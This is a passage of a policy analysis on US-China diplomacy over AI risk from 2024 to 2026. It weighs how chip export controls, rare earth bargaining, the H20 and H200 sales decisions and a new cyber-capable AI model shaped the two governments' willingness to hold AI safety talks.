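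Beijing does not appear to have withdrawn or qualified the Lima pledge after either rule. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman recommended that Washington build on it with official talks about military AI. Sullivan, in a January 2026 essay, and MacCarthy and Schonander, in a July 2026 article, discuss the pledge without mentioning any Chinese retreat from it. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts used the pledge as the basis for a wider set of safeguards, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). The Chinese government's readout of a meeting between Xi and Trump that month included the statement that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan describes as an echo of 2024 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Two months later, the two leaders extended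 the idea to military decisions more generally, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The pledge's survival is only modest evidence of Beijing's goodwill, because it would have been absurd for China to protest a rule on memory chips by announcing that it might let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. An angry government would more probably have refused to discuss further steps, but Beijing had few chances to do so. Sullivan had said in Lima that he was "not projecting" further steps, and after 20 January the new administration showed little interest in any.

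### Why Beijing agreed

The simplest explanation for the pledge is that neither government gave up much of anything by making it. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each already intended to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching a missile on its own, but that they have still made no formal commitments against it.

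That alone doesn't explain the timing, because Beijing could have agreed at Woodside a year earlier. The pledge gave up little militarily, but taking a different position from Russia had some diplomatic drawbacks, and Beijing may have been reluctant to say anything about how it controls its nuclear weapons. Something must have made the pledge more attractive in November 2024 than it had been at Woodside or in September.

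Beijing may have agreed partly for the sake of its reputation. One lesson Xi drew from the Biden years was that major powers should shoulder their responsibilities for world peace, and he named AI as one of the global challenges on which the two countries had to cooperate. A joint statement also presented China as Washington's equal, which signing the Seoul text alongside 60 other countries would not have done. But Beijing did not give the pledge much prominence. The Lowy Institute points out that it came in the last sentence of the main body of the Chinese readout, and reads this as a possible sign of reluctance. Xinhua's headline was about AI cooperation in general.

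The US presidential transition explains the timing better. Camp and Bachman describe the pledge as the Biden administration's final effort to make real progress with China on AI before it left office. Both sides wanted a calm handover, and Xi said he was ready to work with the new administration. A small agreement with a departing president let Beijing show Trump's team that it could be a reasonable partner, with little risk of awkward follow-up. When a reporter asked whether Sullivan had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, the answer was "No, obviously not."

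The case for pressure is the weakest of the four. BIS had last made a major change to the AI chip rules thirteen months before Lima, and Beijing had since refused the broader Seoul text under the same controls. Xi complained about chips in Lima but did not offer the pledge in return for relief, and he got none. Beijing had good reason to expect more controls, so he might have hoped to prevent the rule that BIS issued in December. But if Beijing had made the pledge in exchange for restraint, it would probably have complained of a broken bargain on AI after that rule, and there is no sign that it did.

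Pressure could also have made Beijing more willing to negotiate by making it afraid of American AI, as McGuire expects. Beijing should then have wanted a promise that restrained the United States, but the Lima statement added almost no restraint. The United States had been publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons since 2022, and *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) notes that in October 2024 Biden forbade officials to use AI to bypass the existing launch procedures. At most, a later president might find it slightly more embarrassing to abandon the commitment because it had also been made to China.

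### How a cheap pledge bears on the two claims

In the inequality used earlier, tighter controls are supposed to help by lowering L, the catching up that Beijing would have to forgo. At Lima, L was already about zero, because a promise about the launch decision leaves China free to train any model. Beijing could therefore have accepted with or without controls, and its acceptance is little evidence of whether pressure works. Lima is neither a success nor a failure for the pressure claim, because nobody asked Beijing for anything that pressure was supposed to extract.

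The Lima statement suggests a limit to Beijing's suspicion of American proposals. Suppose Beijing put the harm from friction with Moscow over the pledge at 0.5, and R, the value of the risk reduction on offer, at only 1, since Washington had already made the same promise. With no chip concession, Beijing would accept only if s, its suspicion, was below 0.5. These numbers are invented, but for any real downside, a government that took every American safety proposal for a trap would have refused. Beijing had been under chip controls for two years and regarded them as a violation of its right to develop, yet it still accepted an American proposal about its most sensitive weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the controls made cooperation on AI risk impossible.

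The strong form of the hardening claim could still be defended if Beijing signed for the sake of its image, because it could then have signed even if it strongly doubted that the Americans were sincere. Supporters of the claim would still have to accept that Beijing will agree to American safety proposals while chip controls remain in place, without any relief from them, when a proposal requires little of it and the occasion suits it.

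The Lima statement largely leaves open milder versions of the claim that chip controls made Beijing less willing to negotiate. The controls may have contributed to the year of delay or to Beijing's preference for the narrowest wording available, although Russia's position and China's general secrecy about its nuclear forces would explain both. The statement also does not meet the test set out earlier, in which Beijing would accept a limit on its own AI soon after a tightening of controls and without a chip concession. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", meaning it proved the two governments could do something on AI. A follow-up proposal to restrict China's use of AI in early warning, made in the weeks after the December rule, would have been a harder test, but Washington is not known to have made one.

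## Chips become part of trade bargaining, 2025

In August 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, turned down a Chinese request to relax export controls. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security," she told reporters in Beijing, according to *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald, 2023). On the same visit she raised AI safety as a possible area of cooperation and found "some receptivity". The visit came seven weeks before the October 2023 chip rule, which is one more sign that the rule did not create Beijing's interest in AI talks. But by the summer of 2025 American officials were trading export controls for rare earths, and there is no public sign that they asked Beijing for anything on AI risk.

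### The H20 ban and the Geneva trade truce

The minerals dispute began with tariffs. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Manufacturers use these metals in magnets for cars, fighter jets and missiles, and China refines nearly all of them. Five days later, Washington told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, so that requirement cannot have prompted these first mineral controls.

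Washington justified the ban on security grounds, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It said the restriction would last "for the indefinite future" (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

In May US and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, where the two countries had held talks on AI risk a year earlier, and suspended most of their tariffs on each other for 90 days. On 13 May BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would break US export controls, reasoning that Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. BIS later removed the phrase, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry still said that the guidance "seriously undermined the consensus" reached in Geneva, according to The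 Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported that two days later the ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the guidance.

Beijing was also slow to issue rare earth licences, and some American manufacturers began to shut down operations for lack of supplies. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* interprets the delay as deliberate leverage. Washington responded with new restrictions on exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane. The Commerce Department again cited security, telling software companies that their exports posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China.

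When negotiators met again in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American measures would "come down" once Beijing approved the mineral licences, according to *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute* (Lawless and Moritsugu, 2025). In the same article, Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said bargaining over export controls would be unprecedented, although Trump had lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's request in 2018. US officials were now openly using the controls as part of their trade strategy, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*.

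The London bargain helps in judging the pressure claim because the new restrictions, unlike the first chip controls, came with a clear demand. They therefore fit Drezner's definition of economic coercion, and they had some success. Beijing agreed to speed up licences for civilian users, and in July Washington dropped the software restriction. Both governments mostly reversed steps they had taken that spring, which fits Drezner's expectation that adversaries make limited concessions to each other. Pressure can apparently move Beijing when Washington makes a clear demand, but the demand in this case was for magnets rather than talks on AI risk.

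Transport Topics reported that the most advanced AI chips were not open to negotiation in London. The aggregator Particle.news, in *London Trade Truce Fails to Secure U.S. Access to Military-Grade Rare Earth*, reported that Chinese negotiators linked magnets for weapons to the controls on those chips. If that is correct, Beijing had already decided what it wanted in return for its most valuable minerals, and that demand was unrelated to AI risk.

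### Why the H20 came back

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. A month earlier, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had told senators that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" and had cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was tightening controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). After Nvidia's announcement, he called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025) reports that Lutnick said on 23 July that Washington had offered to lift the H20 controls in exchange for looser restrictions on magnets.

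These accounts suit the people who gave them, because they present a retreat as part of a trade. They also conflict with Transport Topics' report that export controls were not part of the Geneva talks and that advanced AI chips were not part of the London ones. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the change, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, four days before the announcement. Semafor's *Nvidia resumes sale of AI chips to China* (2025) attributed the change mainly to the company's pleas. Bessent also argued that Huawei already made an equivalent chip, so a ban would only cost Nvidia sales. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025).

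The minerals may therefore have been only one cause of the H20's return. Beijing could still conclude that US chip controls were negotiable, since two members of Trump's cabinet had publicly said the chip was part of a bargain over magnets. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

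In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the permitted chips in China. He had first asked for 20 per cent, according to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

The payment made the security case for the controls harder to believe. If the H20 could help a Chinese military supercomputer in April, it could still do so after the US Treasury had taken its share. For a Chinese official who already doubted American security claims, this was good evidence that the reasons for the controls were flexible. It might equally have reassured him, because a government determined to keep China down whatever the consequences would not have allowed the sale.

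### The affiliates rule and the October mineral controls

The next tightening closed a loophole. Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not listed. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, announced on 29 September, automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. The rule covered 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025). American officials had been drafting such a rule by June and had argued about how to time it without disrupting the trade talks. They announced it shortly after a round of talks in Madrid.

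On 9 October Beijing replied with its own version of American export law. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain magnets, parts and chipmaking materials from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. Ten dollars' worth of Chinese terbium could bring a $10,000 component under Beijing's jurisdiction. The notice also covered some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) called these China's first such controls on foreign-made rare earth goods, and noted that they included a 50 per cent ownership rule, ten days after the American one.

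The notice applied directly to the AI industry. Beijing would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for research on AI "with potential military uses", and would in principle refuse exports for military use. The Commerce Ministry defended the controls as a contribution to world peace and non-proliferation, reasons similar to those BIS had given for restricting chips.

Beijing also denied that the export controls were retaliation. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called them "normal actions" to improve the country's export control system, but also complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, in the 20 days after the Madrid talks. Officials can hardly have designed the whole scheme in ten days, so they may well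 have had it ready and waited for a reason to use it.

The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and controls on all critical software. The two sides settled less than three weeks later.

### The Busan truce

Negotiators agreed the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China's Ministry of Commerce paired the two main export control measures in its *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*, with Washington to suspend the affiliates rule and Beijing its 9 October controls, each for a year. The American suspension began on 10 November. The rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*.

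The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that Beijing would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, amounting to the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023, and would end its investigations of American chip companies. The Chinese account contains neither promise in those terms. Neither government's list of commitments mentions AI risk.

Over the year, Beijing had obtained relief from three American measures:

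| American measure | Imposed | Eased | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | Export licences for rare earth magnets |
| Licences for the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | Magnets, according to Lutnick; Nvidia's lobbying and competition from Huawei also played a part |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025, for one year | A one-year suspension of its October mineral controls |

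Beijing's leverage over minerals had given it a way to undo restrictions imposed in 2025, but not earlier ones. The Biden administration's controls on the strongest chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines all survived Busan, and the first large change to them came only with the H200 decision in December. Even this limited relief was more than Xi had got from Biden, who gave him nothing when he asked for relief at Woodside or when he complained again in Lima.

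### How mineral leverage affects the two claims

McGuire's version of the pressure claim depends on Washington closing the loopholes in its controls and keeping them closed until the American lead becomes very wide. The affiliates rule was meant to close one, but it lasted six weeks. Any further tightening now risks leaving American car and weapons factories short of magnets. That risk may shrink as other countries build their own mines and refineries, but this takes years, and until then Beijing can limit how much pressure Washington applies.

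The year's events also made chips a weaker inducement for a deal on AI risk. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a moderately suspicious Beijing (s = 0.3) accepted a deal once Washington added a chip concession worth 2, which raised the deal's value to Beijing from 7 to 9, above the 8 it would give up. Suppose Beijing now expects to win three-quarters of that concession anyway by threatening to withhold minerals. The AI deal then adds chip relief worth only 0.5, which brings its value to 7.5, and Beijing turns it down. Beijing has no reason to accept limits on its AI in exchange for chip relief if it can get that relief by granting mineral export licences, which it can later withdraw.

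The return of the H20 should have been a useful test of the hardening claim, since loosening the controls ought to make Chinese officials less suspicious. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing saw it as a gesture of good faith. But the next day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson publicly condemned "malicious attempts to blockade and keep down China". One press conference is weak evidence, particularly when most of the controls were still in force. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also points out that keeping China dependent on American chips conflicts with Beijing's aim of ending that dependence. Chinese officials who heard Lutnick explain the sale could reasonably see it as an attempt to prolong that dependence.

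### Who raised AI risk in 2025

Sullivan described an incoming Trump team with little interest in the AI talks, and the rest of the record matches his account. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and made American dominance the goal of AI policy. In April, Camp and Bachman noted that the administration had still not said whether it would continue the dialogue with China. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the administration's attitude changed only in spring 2026.

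Xi made the only clear public mention of AI as a subject for the two governments to work on together. In Busan he said it had "good potential" for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and he called for more dialogue between the responsible departments. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes no remark about AI to Trump. Xi did not mention danger or safety, and one item in a list of five is a weak signal, but it came from the Chinese side on the day of a truce that suspended controls on both sides.

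The lack of talks in 2025 is almost no evidence that Beijing was unwilling to negotiate. Washington neither asked for a meeting nor wanted one, so there would almost certainly have been none even if Beijing had been ready to bargain. The lack of talks is much better evidence of American priorities.

If the H20 ban had made Chinese leaders afraid of American AI, as the pressure claim holds, they would have had reason to seek talks on limiting it without waiting for Washington to propose them. No public evidence shows that they did. This counts slightly against the general form of the claim, but not against McGuire's version, in which such fear arises only when the American lead is much wider. Chinese diplomats may have made private approaches that neither side has disclosed, or may have seen no point in approaching an administration so openly uninterested.

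### The multilateral route

Beijing was active on AI governance in 2025, but mostly in forums where Washington had little influence or was absent. At the Paris AI summit in February, China signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States declined, a reversal of their usual positions. Britain also declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could paralyse the industry. The statement was not binding and contained less about catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration, so China could sign it easily.

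In July China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its thirteen points concern the spread of AI, such as through shared data, computing infrastructure and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and ways to share information about threats. These proposals are sensible, and American officials suggested similar measures under Biden, but the plan does not commit China to limiting the development of any model.

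On the same day, 26 July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body meant to promote cooperation and keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

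Some commentary treats the organization as a response to the chip controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, for example, contrasts a Chinese path of open, inclusive AI with an American one based on export controls. Li's warning about monopoly fits this view, as does the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, whose caps on chip imports gave many governments a grievance they shared with China.

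The dates suggest that Li's proposal for an international AI organization continued an older policy. Since 2022, China had used AI governance documents to complain about technology restrictions, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 already called for an international AI institution within the UN framework. Li made his proposal twelve days after Nvidia announced the return of the H20. Beijing then continued the project through the Busan truce and the H200 decision, and completed it when restrictions on chip sales were looser than they had been in years. If the organization had been mainly a protest against the controls, or something to bargain away in return for relief, Beijing would have had several good occasions to slow it down.

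The controls probably did more to help Beijing recruit members for the new organization than to inspire its creation. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that steps taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as a reference to the American chip controls. The suspicion that safety is a pretext for denying technology is also central to the claim that the controls hardened Beijing's position. Beijing benefits when other countries hold this suspicion, whether or not Chinese leaders share it. The new organization did not replace talks with Washington in Chinese policy, since Xi proposed cooperation on AI to Trump three months after Li announced it.

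## Looser chip sales and the Beijing summit, December 2025 to May 2026

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan truce, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China. This loosened the chip controls more than any earlier decision, so it is the best test so far of how looser controls affect Beijing's interest in AI risk talks. Beijing should have lost interest if the pressure claim is right, and become keener and less suspicious if the hardening claim is right. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which fits the hardening claim, but the looser controls may not explain the agreement. None of the chips had reached China by then, mainly because Beijing kept them out, and a new American AI model had alarmed both governments in the meantime.

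### What Washington offered

The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Washington had banned and then released in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the decision did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to DW, Trump wrote that he had told Xi about the decision, that Xi "responded positively", and that the United States would receive 25 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the detailed terms in January. To get a case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, a seller had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and that its shipments to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its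 own customers. The seller also had to give the bureau a list of remote users in China.

American law does not allow a fee on exports, so the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance, which gave it a way to collect its share.

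None of these terms concerned AI risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". There is no public sign that Beijing promised anything on AI risk in return, so supporters of the pressure claim can't say that the US loosened the controls in exchange for a concession.

### How few chips arrived

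By December, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. But in early January Chinese officials asked some of them to halt their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). The week BIS issued its rule, officials told customs agents that the chip was not allowed into the country and told companies not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now".

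Beijing then appeared to relent. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, it approved the purchase of more than 400,000 chips by three of China's largest technology companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, at the end of January, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive. Yet in late February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had still not sold any (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

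A source quoted in Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) said the Chinese had pulled back partly because of changes on the American side, but it was unclear which changes. One possibility is the cap of 75,000 chips per buyer that Washington was discussing by the start of March, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The cap would have limited those three companies to 225,000 chips in total, little more than half of what Beijing had approved.

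Aaj TV reported that by mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Official licence data that a US House committee released in November largely confirm the approvals. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) puts the total approved by 11 May at 879,868 chips, including a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. That is reasonably close to the 750,000 that ten buyers could purchase at 75,000 each. The data show 75,000 for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

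Deliveries began in the summer. On 8 July, reports emerged that Beijing would let leading AI companies buy a limited number of H200s if they explained why they needed them (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first sizeable batches reached the mainland in August, although Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their chips outside it (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

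| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD ask to sell, by 11 May 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Broadband Breakfast |
| Washington approves, by the same date | 879,868 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Beijing considers letting companies buy, July 2026 | Perhaps fewer than 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| ByteDance and Tencent receive, by mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 between them | Deccan Chronicle |

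The last figure is about 2 per cent of what Washington had approved. A few other companies may have received similar batches, but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

### Why Beijing refused what it had asked for

By the time the relief that Xi had sought from Biden came, his government cared more about protecting Chinese chipmakers. Each H200 that Alibaba bought would mean one less order for Huawei, and Chinese chips improve partly because large customers have to use them. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told senators in April that Beijing was holding companies back to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Lutnick had an interest in explaining why a policy he supported had produced no sales, but Beijing's earlier conduct supports his account.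 It had effectively blocked the much weaker H20 from around August 2025, within weeks of Washington's promise to allow it again.

Beijing also distrusted the chips themselves. Aaj TV's sources said the chips' detour through the United States raised fears of tampering or hidden weaknesses, and new Chinese regulations on supply-chain security had led officials to look for foreign dependencies to remove. Beijing may also have disliked the requirement to list remote users, because a Chinese cloud company would have had to tell Washington, through Nvidia, who was using its data centre. No Chinese official is known to have objected to that condition specifically, but it resembles, on a small scale, the monitoring that a limit on AI development would need.

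The offer might not have lasted either, given Washington's reversals over the H20, and a company that built its data centres around American chips could have lost its supplier a year later. On 21 January, six days after the H200 rule took effect, a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict AI chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

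The Standard's article said Beijing's block might be a tactic to win concessions from Washington. This does not explain the July easing well, because Beijing is not known to have received anything in return. The Straits Times attributes the easing to soaring demand for AI chips, which Chinese laboratories could not meet from other sources.

Beijing still cared about export controls in general. In the days before the May summit, its Commerce Ministry publicly attacked the MATCH Act, a US bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and make the Netherlands and Japan follow, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Imported machines would help Chinese companies make their own chips, while imported H200s would compete with those chips. Beijing's behaviour makes sense if it mainly wanted relief that would speed up its self-reliance.

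December's decision is a limited test of the pressure claim because China's supply of computing power had hardly changed by May. A supporter of the claim can fairly argue that Beijing was still under almost as much pressure as before. The hardening claim depends more on how Chinese officials judge American intentions, which an announcement can affect even if no chips are delivered. There is little sign that this one improved their view. The sale itself prompted new suspicions in Beijing about tampering, and in July a Chinese embassy spokesperson was still objecting to the "weaponisation" of technology.

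Beijing's refusal to take H200s without conditions also meant that Washington could not have gained much on AI risk by offering them. Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines might have been worth more to Beijing, but Washington did not offer them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, opposed any such trade, writing in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington should reject "chips for safety" as it had in 2024.

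### Mythos and Washington's change of mind

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that the company would not release it to the public. Programs that run banks, hospitals and government databases contain unnoticed flaws. A model that finds them can help defenders fix them, but it can also help attackers break in first. Singer writes that Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5, had already found flaws that experts had missed for decades.

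Mythos ended the Trump administration's indifference to AI risk talks. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a meeting with leaders of America's largest banks about their vulnerability shook Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he privately advised that the government review future models before release. Technology companies objected, and the White House assured them that reviews would be voluntary. Officials also quietly began discussing an emergency channel for AI with Beijing. Four days before the summit, one official told reporters, "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter."

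Washington now wanted to keep these abilities from criminals, but it could not do so just by restricting American companies. Singer expected Chinese models to match these abilities soon, and Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so criminals anywhere could download and run them.

Chinese attention to AI risk also increased. State media were sceptical of Mythos at first but later noted its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential Beijing think tank, cited Mythos as evidence that managing AI risk had become a global issue, aisafetychina reported. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI safety a shared challenge for China and the United States.

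Mythos may have made AI risk a more urgent subject in Beijing, but Chinese interest in talks came earlier. After Xi's remark in Busan and Zhao Hai's call in January for the talks to resume, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

Sullivan, who had earlier found Chinese leaders in no hurry, said in May 2026 that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". He had been out of government for sixteen months and gave no specific evidence. Singer offers some independent support. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the lab's results resembled his company's.

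Comments by Remler, the former State Department official, give the pressure claim more support. He said many Chinese engineers were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Even before Mythos appeared, leaders of the top Chinese laboratories had complained of a shortage of computing power, and some had said they might never catch up. Laboratory leaders have a reason to stress the shortage, since they want their government to let them buy more chips, but Beijing's decision to ease the H200 block in July suggests that the shortage was real.

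### What the two governments agreed in Beijing

After Trump and Xi's summit on 14 and 15 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. According to aisafetychina, Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected them to start within four to eight weeks.

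Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together" on "standard guardrails", according to The Next Web. The White House fact sheet of 17 May referred to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a visit by Xi to Washington in the autumn. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reviewed the summit the following week and found that Washington had issued no statement like Beijing's on an AI dialogue (*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

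These differences explain why later reports seem to contradict one another. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders discussed shared safety standards but reached no agreement. Chow (2026) wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to a new round of talks. The two accounts are compatible because both governments expected to talk but signed nothing on AI. The Foreign Ministry announced a spoken promise, and Bessent confirmed its substance, but there was no joint text, agenda or date.

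This was a promise to meet, which ranks below the Lima statement on the scale of engagement. By 10 July, when Bessent's eight weeks ran out, the governments had announced few details. They held their first exchange under the agreement later in the year.

American officials also gave different accounts of whether the leaders discussed chips. In Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026), Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," and added that it was up to China whether to approve H200 purchases. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed the H200. But Greer was describing one bilateral meeting, while Trump was describing two days of conversation. Washington had also already licensed the chips, so the remaining obstacle was China's import decision, not an American export control. Greer told Bloomberg that between 15 and 17 American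 chief executives had spoken at Thursday's meeting about their companies' concerns, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined the trip at the last minute, so the H200 may have come up as one of those concerns.

If Greer's account is accurate, Chinese leaders passed up an opportunity that they had taken at Woodside and Lima. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) says that relief from the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing because they had pushed Chinese companies towards self-reliance. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also cites Beijing's reduced urgency. A supporter of the hardening claim might say instead that looser controls had removed the grievance, but this is less convincing because Beijing was turning away chips that Washington had released.

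Chinese experts supported talks but repeated earlier warnings. On the first day of the summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that AI security should not become a justification for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. She favoured exchanging methods for testing models, but said that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Looser chip sales had not removed the suspicion behind the hardening claim, at least among scholars.

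### What brought AI risk back

The summit calendar explains part of the timing. Trump and Xi needed results to announce, and a dialogue on AI was an easy one. Terzer (2026) reports in *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* that the Iran war had delayed the meeting. The delay may have moved it from before the release of Mythos to after it. But a summit alone was not enough, since Xi had proposed cooperation on AI when the two met in Busan in October 2025 and nothing followed.

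Xi was willing to discuss AI at both meetings, but Washington was willing only in May, after American officials changed their minds in the weeks following Mythos's appearance. That change best explains the agreement, which is therefore weaker evidence about Beijing than its timing suggests.

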